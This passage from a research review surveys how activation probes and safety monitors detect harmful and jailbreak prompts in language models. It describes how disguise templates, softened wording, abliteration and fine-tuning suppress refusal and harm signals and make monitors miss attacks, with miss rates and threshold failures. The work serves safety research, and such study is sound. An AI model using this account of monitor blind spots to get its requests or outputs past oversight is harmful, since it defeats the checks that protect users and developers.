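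These counts are too small for precise estimates. The attack ran for only 50 steps and weighted evasion heavily, so a longer or better-balanced search might be more effective. Hu and colleagues also warn that SALO may miss encoded requests, because the pattern appears only if the model recognises the harmful meaning.

### Is it harm or refusal that survives?

Zhao and colleagues found jailbreaks that suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. This may not be the general rule. Both of the studies above began by looking for refusal. One traced the refusal direction back through the network, and the other looked for activations that could trigger a refusal. If their descriptions are right, part of the refusal signal itself survives on prompts that the model answers.

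A harm signal can survive a successful jailbreak because refusal builds up across many heads and tokens, and the jailbreak only has to weaken the signal where the signal controls the reply. Arditi and colleagues measured the effect of a suffix only at the last token, so their result does not rule out a strong signal elsewhere.

The evidence also does not show that the surviving signal is purely refusal. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* derives its refusal direction by comparing harmful and harmless requests, which confounds refusal with harmfulness. The copying experiment has a similar problem, because moving the activation for "bomb" into a prompt about cake may simply change the subject the model detects in the request, which would then lead it to refuse. Hu and colleagues trained SALO on safety datasets, so it may well detect harmful subject matter as much as refusal.

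Researchers could distinguish a harm signal from a refusal signal by testing the surviving heads and SALO on harmless requests that the model refuses, as Zhao and colleagues did with their two tokens.

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, provide some evidence that a harm signal appears before refusal. They used a second model to translate Gemma-3-27B's activations into plain language while it processed unsafe medical requests. The translations included safety concerns while Gemma was still reading the requests, including six harmful ones that it went on to answer. Signs of refusal appeared mainly once it began to reply. This fits the idea that a model can recognise harm without refusing, but the sample is small and the requests were not jailbreaks. The translating model can also add its own knowledge, so its text is not a direct record of the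 activations.

### Which layers to read

Several studies find the strongest signal in the middle layers. SALO reads layers 5 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 10 to 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. Narrowing the Qwen window to layers 10 to 15 reduced the AUROC on XSTest from 0.946 to 0.860, so the useful information seems to extend over a fairly wide range. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) instead measured how uncertain the model's next-word predictions are at each layer and how that uncertainty changes along the prompt. This jailbreak signal was also strongest in the middle layers and weaker at the final one.

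But in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found that the harm signal at the last token keeps growing into the late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, scores for harmful prompts were near zero in about the first eight layers, then rose steadily, while scores for harmless prompts stayed flat or fluctuated. The researchers computed a new harm direction at each layer, so they could follow the signal even if the model changed how it represented harm. A single direction from a middle layer might miss the signal after such a change.

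Their detector, which uses the shape of this rise, had an F1 of 0.958 on WildJailbreak with Llama-3.1-8B. Like the detector built from attention heads, it was tested on labelled prompts rather than a set of successful attacks. The late-layer signal could therefore be weaker on jailbreaks that succeed. The successful rewriting and code-obfuscation prompts that Chua and colleagues examined showed no late rise.

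### Reasoning models can lose the refusal later

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the refusal signal can also disappear after the prompt ends. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token up to the end of the model's reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the probe's score rose and stayed high through most of the reasoning. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed template that closes the reasoning just before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

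Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small group of attention heads, mostly in the deeper layers, that reduce refusal. Disabling 3% of the heads cut the share of harmful answers to below 10%. They also selected the 700 training examples with the largest drops from 40,000. Training on these alone cut harmful answers on one benchmark from 32% to 5% in an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of the larger R1.

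Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied some of the same distilled models but found the collapse at the start of the reasoning rather than the end. The refusal signal partly persisted while the model read a harmful prompt, then fell at the first token the model generated. Forcing the 8-billion-parameter model to begin with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", reduced its harmful answers from 37% to 4%.

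The two studies may have measured different signals. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on AdvBench requests that the model refused and UltraChat requests that it answered, so the probe could have learned to detect harm. Yang and colleagues took their refusal directions from attention heads linked to safety in related chat models. Perhaps the model stops preparing to refuse when it starts reasoning but still represents the subject as harmful until the reasoning ends. Nobody has tested this by running both measurements on the same replies.

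Both studies dealt mainly with plain harmful requests, and jailbreaks may interfere earlier. Yang and colleagues trained an artificial token to restore refusal at the start of the reasoning. With this token, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests on one benchmark, but to 25% of requests with adversarial suffixes. They suggest that jailbreaks often change the model's judgement of harm before it starts to reason, which would make restoring refusal afterwards less effective.

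A model's reasoning can also determine whether it refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated several chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and several answers for each chain. Once they fixed the chain, the answers varied much less. In one example, a distilled model almost always complied with a request about identity theft when its reasoning began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might", but always refused when it began "someone is asking me how to".

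When the same prompt can lead to either refusal or compliance, a probe on the prompt gives the same score in both cases, because the prompt's activations are identical. For any one prompt, the probe's failures are therefore independent of the model's. If the two fail together more often than chance would predict, the cause must be differences between prompts. A probe on the model's reasoning may fail together with the model even on a single prompt, because it reads activations that change along with the decision.

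## Why do probes miss disguised requests even when signs of harm are present?

A probe can miss a disguised request because it reads the wrong token, or because it learned from its training examples to recognise something other than harm. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda gives evidence of the first problem by testing probes trained only on plainly worded prompts. These probes flagged about 95% of plain harmful requests, but only 64 to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates.

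### The same requests with and without a jailbreak

The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system that uses a probe to determine whether to switch on an extra refusal step. Each probe reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, compresses it to 64 numbers and estimates whether the prompt is unsafe. To isolate the effect of the disguise, Doda made 900 disguised prompts for each model by placing harmful requests from SorryBench inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench, both public test sets.

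| Model | Plain harmful requests flagged | Disguised versions flagged | Drop | Harmless XSTest requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 22.8 points | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 7.7 points | 32.5% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 31.4 points | 36.0% |

The same probes flagged at least 99% of AdvBench requests and 96% of plain HarmBench requests. They could therefore detect harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, and the drop in detection comes from the templates.

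The probes missed 28%, 13% and 36% of all the disguised requests. Doda did not generate any replies, so the experiment doesn't show which requests the models would have answered. The miss rates could well be higher among those requests. These probes read the last token of the prompt, where activations tend to reflect refusal, so they may miss a request partly because the model is about to answer it.

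### Would a wider probe help?

The compression to 64 numbers is an obvious possible cause, because the probe can't use anything that the compression discards. Doda therefore trained wider probes, up to 1,024 numbers. Detection of disguised requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama, fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3, and ended almost unchanged on Mistral, at 87.6%.

The original probes captured little of the main difference between the jailbreaks they missed and plain harmless prompts, which helps explain the misses. Doda measured this difference by subtracting the average activation for plain harmless prompts from the average for the missed jailbreaks. Only 2.4 to 3.5% of the resulting direction's squared length lay within the part of activation space that the probe reads. In Llama, whose activations contain 4,096 numbers, a random direction would average 64/4,096, or 1.6%. For the direction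 between plain harmful and plain harmless prompts, the figure was 9 to 13%.

Extra width lets a probe use more directions, but plain training prompts can't show which of them matter for disguised requests.

### Harm that fades before the last token

Doda next ran the same probes on every token of the missed prompts. In some of these prompts, a search found the exact tokens of the original request inside the template. In every such case, the probe scored above the threshold on the request's own tokens but below it on the prompt's last token.

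| Model | Jailbreaks missed | Original request located | Highest score within the request | Score at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 250 | 87 | 0.998 | 0.174 |
| Mistral-7B | 118 | 65 | 0.998 | 0.168 |
| OLMo3-7B | 328 | 127 | 0.946 | 0.121 |

In these misses, the same probe flags the request at one token but no longer flags it at a later one. Plain harmful requests, by contrast, still scored about 0.9 or more at the last token. But the search located the request in only 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks. The probe may have missed the others for a different reason, especially if their templates changed the request's wording.

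Scoring every token and keeping the maximum, a simple remedy suggested by the table, flagged 100% of the jailbreaks on all three models but also 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts. On Llama, the highest score in a harmless prompt averaged 0.998, the same as for the harmful requests in the table.

That failure also weakens the positional evidence. If harmless prompts reach 0.998 at some position, a score of 0.998 within a harmful request does not by itself mean that the probe detected harm there. A better check would put harmless requests into the same templates and compare the scores at the same positions.

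The false alarms probably occur because the probe was trained only on last tokens, and activations at other tokens differ in many ways unrelated to harm. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a milder form of the problem for other concepts. Taking the maximum over tokens gave a lower AUROC than reading the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. The directions in that experiment also came from the last token, so the result does not rule out probes trained on every token. SALO, the detector by Hu and colleagues, keeps the strongest match across the prompt and works well, but they trained it to use that match.

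Doda then tried a model of the whole sequence of activations. It compresses the activation at each of the user's tokens to 64 numbers, z₁ to z_T, and compares two statistical descriptions of how such sequences develop. One description comes from plain harmful prompts and the other from plain harmless ones. The score is

s = (1/T) × [log p_harmful(z₁…z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁…z_T)]

where T is the number of tokens and each p is the probability of the sequence under one description. Dividing by T stops long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long.

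This trajectory model caught most of the jailbreaks that the original probes missed: 236 of 250 for Llama, 106 of 118 for Mistral and 310 of 328 for OLMo3. Its false alarm rate on XSTest was also lower than theirs, between 6% and 15%. Since it was trained on the same plain prompts as the original probes, the activations must contain information that separates these jailbreaks from harmless XSTest requests.

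That information may not be about harm. None of the harmless prompts in the test were disguised, so the model could have succeeded by detecting the templates. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, show how misleading this kind of test can be. They scored harmfulness from Llama-3.1-8B's attention patterns, using a classifier trained only on plain prompts. The AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89 when they encoded only the harmful prompts, in schemes such as base64, but fell to about 0.5, the level of chance, when they encoded the harmless prompts too.

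### Misses among the requests a model answers

Other experiments did record the model's replies. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, ranging from indirect to blunt but all asking for the same thing. Gemma-4-31B complied in at least one of eight sampled replies for 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. For 86% of the requests that Gemma refused when blunt but answered when softer, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful in light of the original request, so the indirect versions were not just asking for something milder.

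Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts, then compared its performance on the requests that Gemma refused and those it answered. These are the results for the indirect versions:

| Monitor | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last token of request | 67% | 21% | 79% |
| Probe that weights all tokens | 71% | 22% | 78% |
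| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 76% |
| Llama Guard 3 (text classifier) | 26% | 4% | 96% |
| Qwen3Guard (text classifier) | 55% | 26% | 74% |
| WildGuard (text classifier) | 63% | 47% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text classifier) | 63% | 55% | 45% |

The linear probe missed 57% of the indirect requests overall but 79% of those that Gemma answered. If the probe's misses were independent of Gemma's failures to refuse, both would have failed on about 30% of the requests. Both actually failed on about 42%.

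The harm signal was still present in these requests, but it was too weak to cross a strict threshold. Karne measured it at the last instruction token, in standard deviations of the scores for ordinary harmless prompts. Answered requests averaged between +1.2 and +1.5, below Latent Guard's threshold of +2.1, while refused ones averaged between +3.1 and +4.9. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on the indirect requests, so it would have looked quite reliable by that usual summary measure.

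Softer wording also lowered the refusal signal, which explains why the probes missed the requests that Gemma was most likely to answer. The text classifiers, which don't read Gemma's activations, caught fewer of the answered requests too, so part of the overlap comes from inputs that are hard for every safeguard. But two of the text classifiers did much better than the probes, so some signs of harm remained in the text.

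Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern with jailbreak templates. Llama-3.1-8B answered 27 of 100 disguised harmful requests. At a threshold that blocked about 6% of harmless prompts, their attention-based score caught 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones, a conditional miss rate of 85%. Successful requests also tended to score lower than failed ones when there was no template. A model that refuses requests it represents as harmful will mostly answer those it represents as less harmful, and a score based on the same representation will rank those requests low. On Mistral, which answered most harmful requests even without a template, the score was about as likely to rank a successful request above a failed one as below it.

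### What a probe learns from its training examples

Reading a different token won't help if the probe has learned to recognise something other than harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes mostly learn the phrasing and vocabulary of their training prompts. They trained probes on the last token's activations in seven models, with Alpaca as the harmless data. Accuracy was nearly perfect on new prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on AdvBench, a different dataset of harmful requests. Probes trained on harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval caught 12 to 43% of AdvBench requests, and those trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught 0.4 to 15%.

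None of these requests were disguised, and the probes in *Before the Last Token* caught at least 99% of the same dataset. The training data probably explains the difference. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions are mostly questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench are mostly instructions. A probe could separate the training prompts well by telling questions from instructions, but it would then classify most AdvBench requests as harmless.

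Wang and colleagues ran several tests of what their probes had learned. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually reached more than 95% accuracy on prompts from the training datasets, so a probe can also score well on those prompts without detecting harm.

They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63 to 92% of the resulting harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, they flagged 79% of the prompts made from AdvBench requests, but only 4% after GPT-4o reworded those prompts. The probes had evidently learned a lot about how the harmful requests in their training data were phrased. They also reacted to vocabulary, flagging 40 to 80% of the harmless XSTest requests.

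Probes failed on new datasets to a similar degree whether they read the first, middle or last layer. Using base models instead of chat models also made little difference, so refusal training is not the main cause.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether the requests were safe, the models judged at least 96% of the AdvBench and HarmBench requests correctly. This shows that the models can recognise the harm when asked, but the question itself may have prompted that judgement, so it may not have been present in the activations the probes read.

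The researchers' experiments don't support their broad claim that superficial learning is "inherent to the probing paradigm". Style and harm varied together in their training data, so a probe couldn't learn which of the two the labels described. Training on data in which style and harm vary independently might produce a better probe.

### Predicting success instead of harm

A developer could train a probe to predict whether the model will comply, instead of whether the request is harmful. Such a probe would be an ideal second safeguard, since it would flag the requests that get past refusal. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested probes of this kind on five open models. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, which gave 10,800 attempts including the original requests. An automated grader decided which attempts had produced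 harmful output. The probes predicted whether each attempt would succeed using only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

The probes did well when tested on the attack methods they were trained on. To see whether they would also detect new attacks, Kirch and colleagues repeatedly left one of the ten most successful methods out of training and tested the probes on it. The ranges below cover one linear and two non-linear kinds of probe. Guessing would give 50% on the balanced test of known methods.

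| Model | Accuracy on known attack methods | Average accuracy on a method left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79–81% | 41–51% |

The probes were of little use against jailbreak methods they were not trained on, except on Ministral. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal features. A simpler possibility is that the probes learned to identify the method. Success rates varied greatly between methods, from almost zero to more than 90% on Ministral, so a probe could predict success fairly well this way, but it would fail on methods outside its training data.

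However, the probes had learned something that affects the models' behaviour. When the researchers shifted activations in the direction that a non-linear probe associated with success, the models' average compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 21% to 41%. Shifting them in the opposite direction lowered it to about 5%.

Luo and colleagues had more success with this approach. They trained a new classifier to predict whether an attack would succeed, using the same attention measurements that had ranked successful attacks below failed ones. Its AUROC was 0.93 on the disguised harmful requests and 0.875 on a family of templates left out of training. The measurements therefore contained signs that an attack would succeed, but the harmfulness score didn't use them. However, the template families were all fairly similar, and the AUROC was 0.725 on a more varied collection of jailbreaks.

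Another option is to look for the disguise. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) train a small module to separate a request's goal from its framing, using pairs of requests that share only the goal or only the framing. Their detector then flags unusual framing, and they report that it improves jailbreak detection across several model families. Such a detector doesn't need to recognise harm, so its usefulness depends heavily on how often it flags harmless fiction and role-play.

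### Legitimate work on a dangerous subject

Probes can also make the opposite error and flag legitimate requests. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested them on pairs of requests about the same subject, one harmful and one legitimate, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. Each probe used the direction between the average activations for AdvBench and Alpaca requests, with a threshold set to catch about 95% of AdvBench requests.

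The main test had 70 pairs. The second column below gives the AUROC on a broad test of AdvBench requests against harmless XSTest requests.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests flagged | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
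| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The Llama model and the smaller Qwen model were abliterated, but the unmodified models showed the same pattern.

At the same thresholds, the probes blocked at most 3 of the 250 harmless XSTest requests. Those requests only sound dangerous, while the matched pairs contain legitimate work on dangerous subjects. A probe can ignore the word "kill" and still react to requests about malware, so a low false-alarm rate on XSTest is weak evidence of how it will handle a security researcher's requests.

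The probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83 to 93% of pairs, but a probe in use has to apply one threshold to every subject. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and a legitimate one scores 7, while a harmful request about fraud scores 6 and a legitimate one scores 4. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, yet any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also blocks the legitimate malware request. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23 to 33%.

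Other probes fitted to the same broad data blocked fewer legitimate requests but missed more harmful ones. Logistic regression and two non-linear classifiers blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests and caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones.

Training on matched pairs worked much better. On three of the models, probes trained on some of the pairs reached an AUROC of 0.98 or higher on the others, and 0.93 to 0.98 on two separate collections of pairs. This is good evidence that probes need not learn superficially.

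The result is weaker evidence that the probes had learned to recognise harmful purposes, because the wording of the requests still largely predicted the correct label. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of about 0.95 after training on the same pairs. Language models had drafted the requests, and Schwarz was the only human reviewer. The exact false-alarm rates also depend on how similar the requests in each pair are, and may not match those on real traffic.

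### Could a topic detector outlast a jailbreak?

A probe that reacts to a dangerous subject might catch some jailbreaks that get past the model's own refusal, because many jailbreaks change who seems to be asking, or why, but leave the subject in the prompt. For example, persona framing can make a request for malware look like part of a story, but the prompt is still about malware. A probe that depended on the request's apparent purpose could fail along with the refusal. This is an inference, since Schwarz did not test jailbreaks, and it would not apply to encoded requests, which hide the subject as well.

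Some of the harm signals that persisted in earlier experiments may reflect a request's subject rather than its harmfulness. Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal stayed high under persona framing, but they derived their harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests from AdvBench with ordinary chatbot conversations. Schwarz trained probes on a very similar comparison, and they largely failed to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same subject.

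The number of legitimate requests such a probe would block depends on how many concern dangerous subjects. If a service received 100 harmful requests a day and 10,000 legitimate ones on the same subjects, the Llama probe would catch all 100 and block about 9,860 of the others at the rates in the table. Schwarz also built probes from a broader reference collection, with a correction for how activations normally vary. In the main test, they caught 87 to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13 to 26% of the legitimate ones. They would still block at least 1,300 legitimate requests a day in this example. On the other collections of pairs, the same probes caught as few as 56% of the harmful requests.

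Better training data can improve this trade-off. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports a similar problem in probes for prompt injection. When the harmless examples were copies of the attacked conversations without the attack, the median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87. For probes trained on such copies, it was 0.98, at least in applications the training data covered.

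Training a detector on harmless examples that resemble attacks can make it miss real attacks. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard, a text classifier, on harmful requests in their original wording, and it caught 42% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Adding 1,350 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones reduced this to 4%. Many of the added prompts were indirect, so the classifier learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. When trained on indirect, direct and blunt versions of both harmful and harmless requests, the classifier caught 89% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered and flagged only 1.1% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. Karne did not try this with an activation probe.

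Even with ideal training data, a probe could not classify every request correctly, because some of the relevant facts are not in the prompt. A request to analyse a piece of malware may have the same wording whether it comes from an investigator or someone who plans to use it. The activations would then be identical, so no probe on the prompt could tell the two requests apart.

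## What happens to the probe when training removes refusal or ties it to the harm signal?

A probe that relies on a model's refusal signal should fail once that signal is gone. Llorente-Saguer tested this on abliterated models, whose weights have been edited so that they can no longer write the refusal direction. Linear probes separated plainly worded harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well in these models as in the versions that still refuse.

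### Probes on abliterated models

The study covered 12 small models, with a base, an instruction-tuned and an abliterated model from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The test set also included two other collections of harmful requests and the harmless XSTest requests that sound dangerous.

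These probes use the whole request instead of a single token, taking the highest value of each number in the activation vector across all tokens. Llorente-Saguer also stripped the final punctuation from every request, because AdvBench requests end with a full stop and Alpaca requests almost never do. Otherwise, punctuation alone would have separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99.

The table compares probes fitted separately on each instruction-tuned model and its abliterated version.

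| Family | AUROC, instruction-tuned | AUROC, abliterated | Detection at 1% false alarms, instruction-tuned | Detection at 1% false alarms, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 83% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 79% | 75% |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 86% | 89% |
| Gemma-3 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 77% | 74% |

For the separately fitted probes in the table, removing refusal changed AUROC by up to 0.007 and the detection rate by up to 12 percentage points. The largest drop in detection rate, on Qwen2.5, may be partly chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the abliterated model runs from 46% to 84%. Llorente-Saguer summarises the effect as a change in AUROC of at most 0.003, but that figure matches a different comparison, which reused the direction from the instruction-tuned model on the abliterated one. The reused direction scored within 0.003 of a direction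 fitted on the abliterated model itself, so an existing probe direction did not need replacing.

An abliterated model answers most harmful requests, so a probe's overall miss rate on it should be close to its conditional miss rate. For these four models, the estimated overall miss rate is therefore 11 to 28% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It can only be estimated because Llorente-Saguer recorded activations but not replies. Still, it is far below the rate for a probe that detected only refusal, which would miss every harmful request the model answered.

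The result does not carry over directly to jailbreaks. Abliteration changes the model's weights but not the request, whereas a jailbreak changes the text of the request and may also suppress the harm signal. All the test prompts were single, cleanly written requests in English. The 12 models had 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, although larger Qwen3.5 models, with up to 9 billion, gave similar results.

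### Two directions 73 degrees apart

Llorente-Saguer compared the direction read from the request's tokens with one read at the final post-instruction token, where Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction. In the four instruction-tuned models, the two directions were about 73° apart on average, a cosine similarity of roughly 0.3.

Llorente-Saguer tested whether the probe on the request depended on the second direction by removing that direction from the stored activations and fitting new probes on what was left. The table gives the AUROC before and after removal.

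| Model | Request tokens, before | Request tokens, after | Final post-instruction token, before | Final post-instruction token, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.929 | 0.949 | 0.991 | 0.719 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.802 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.601 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.729 |

The removal badly damaged probes at the final post-instruction token but barely affected probes on the request. Even without refitting, the request probes lost at most 0.004.

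This is qualified evidence that a probe can work without the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer chose the second direction because it separated harmful from harmless requests, and did not check that removing it stopped the models from refusing. The removal also took place after the model had finished computing, so it could not affect later layers as an intervention during the computation would.

The angle between the two directions alone is weak evidence of whether they are independent. Llorente-Saguer applied each direction to the activations from which the other was derived, and the AUROC was still between 0.91 and 1.00. A jailbreak that changed the activations along one direction could therefore affect a probe that uses the other.

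### The probe that weakens along with refusal

Abliteration is a deliberate edit, but refusals can also weaken by accident. Developers often fine-tune a chat model on ordinary data for a particular task, which can make it answer harmful requests even though the data contains none. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used this effect to compare probes at two tokens. They trained probes on eight chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters.

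In 84 of the 138, fine-tuning had raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by at least 10 percentage points. The researchers measured how well the old probe still separated the two kinds of request by

d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / spread of the scores

and compared it with the value in the original model. They also put scores on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 its average for harmful ones. These are the results for the 84 models with weakened refusals:

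| Measure | Last instruction token | Final post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the original d′ that remained (median) | 103% | 38% |
| Harmful requests missed at the original threshold | At most 3% | 39% (median) |
| Typical score of harmful requests that the model answered | 0.95 | 0.39 |

At the last instruction token, the probe worked as well as before, even in a model that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. If the probe missed at most 3% of all harmful requests, its miss rate among those the model answered was at most 3.3%. Zhao and colleagues had seen similar stability after fine-tuning models on harmful instructions.

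At the final post-instruction token, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests less well in models that answered more of the harmful ones after fine-tuning (rank correlation −0.87). Within a single model, the harmful requests it answered had moved further towards the harmless side than those it still refused, scoring 0.39 against 0.62. The conditional miss rate at this token was therefore probably higher than the overall miss rate of 39%, though Cao and colleagues don't report it. The original model's scores poorly predicted which requests the fine-tuned model would answer, so the answered requests were not simply those that had been borderline from the start.

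Fine-tuning would be expected to cause some change at this token, because it trains the model on replies and the model computes the first word of its reply there. As a control, the researchers trained a probe to recognise long requests, a property unrelated to harm. At the same token, this length probe kept 58% of its separation where refusal had weakened and 72% where it had not. The harmfulness probe kept 38% and 87%, so it followed the refusals much more closely than general disruption would explain.

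The stable probe performed poorly on harmful requests from new sources. Cao and colleagues trained it on harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and harmless ones from other datasets, so it could rely partly on differences between the sources. When they tested the original models on two new collections of harmful requests, keeping the threshold set on the training sources, the probe at the last instruction token flagged only 27 to 51% of them, while the one at the final post-instruction token flagged 97 to 99%.

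The latter also flagged 47 to 83% of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, while the probe at the last instruction token flagged 1 to 6%. A developer who moves the probe to the last instruction token to make it depend less on refusal may therefore miss many harmful requests until the training examples and threshold suit the traffic.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

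In all 138 models, the old probe still had an AUROC of at least 0.981 at the final post-instruction token. It ranked nearly all harmful requests above harmless ones but missed many harmful requests because their scores had fallen below the unchanged threshold.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found a more severe version after deliberately removing refusal. They fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, after which the models refused almost nothing. A probe from the original model then had an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995, depending on the model, layer and training run. But at its original threshold, it classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 measurements.

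A simple case shows how both can be true. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector d to every activation. The probe's score becomes

w·(x + d) + b = (w·x + b) + w·d

If fine-tuning adds the same vector d to every activation, the score from a linear probe with weights w shifts by w·d for every request. The requests keep their order, so the AUROC stays the same, but if w·d is large and negative, every score falls below the threshold and the probe flags nothing. Real fine-tuning does not move all activations equally, but Lee and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy fell as the overall shift in its scores grew.

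The developer can set a new threshold using only harmless prompts, which are easy to collect. When Lee and colleagues tried this on four of the models, accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%, so this fix is unreliable.

They also found that base models separated the same prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, close to the 0.946 to 0.976 of their chat versions. Most of the signal the probe uses must therefore come from pretraining, which helps explain why removing refusal does not erase it. Part of that signal is vocabulary, since a classifier that only counted words reached about 0.84.

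Ordinary instruction tuning can also disable an old probe. Llorente-Saguer applied the direction from each base model to its instruction-tuned successor. In three model families, the old direction's AUROC was at most 0.010 below that of a direction fitted on the successor. In Gemma-3, the harm direction rotated by 73°. The old direction still had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only 17.5% of harmful requests, compared with 75.1% for a newly fitted direction. Removing refusal from the instruction-tuned model had little effect on that new direction, which still caught 69.1% on the abliterated version.

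Gemma-3 may be an exception. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, transferred probes from four base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) to their instruction-tuned successors and to reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found a related but less reliable effect with probes that predict the information a model refuses to give.

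The probes that Tsatsos transferred also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests written to sound harmful. Evidently, they kept their sensitivity to alarming content along with whatever they had learned about harm.

Probes can also keep working after deliberate attacks on the weights. In *Trojan-Speak*, Sel, He and colleagues (2026) report AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for probes on adversarially fine-tuned models.

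### Training refusal to follow the harm signal

Chua and colleagues instead used the harm signal to strengthen refusal. They had found that jailbreaks often suppress only the harm signal or only the refusal signal. Their training method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), aims to make the two signals rise together, so that an attack has to suppress both.

For each training prompt, HARC measures

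p_harm = cos(x_inst, v_harm) and p_ref = cos(x_post, v_ref)

Here x_inst and x_post are the activations at the last instruction token and a post-instruction token, and v_harm and v_ref are the harmfulness and refusal directions. For a harmful request, the coupling loss is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Each term is positive until its signal reaches a chosen margin m, so training pushes both signals up to m. For a harmless request the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both down to zero or below. A similar loss applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because some attacks hide the harm in the prompt but not in the reply. HARC also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests and penalises changes to its replies to harmless ones.

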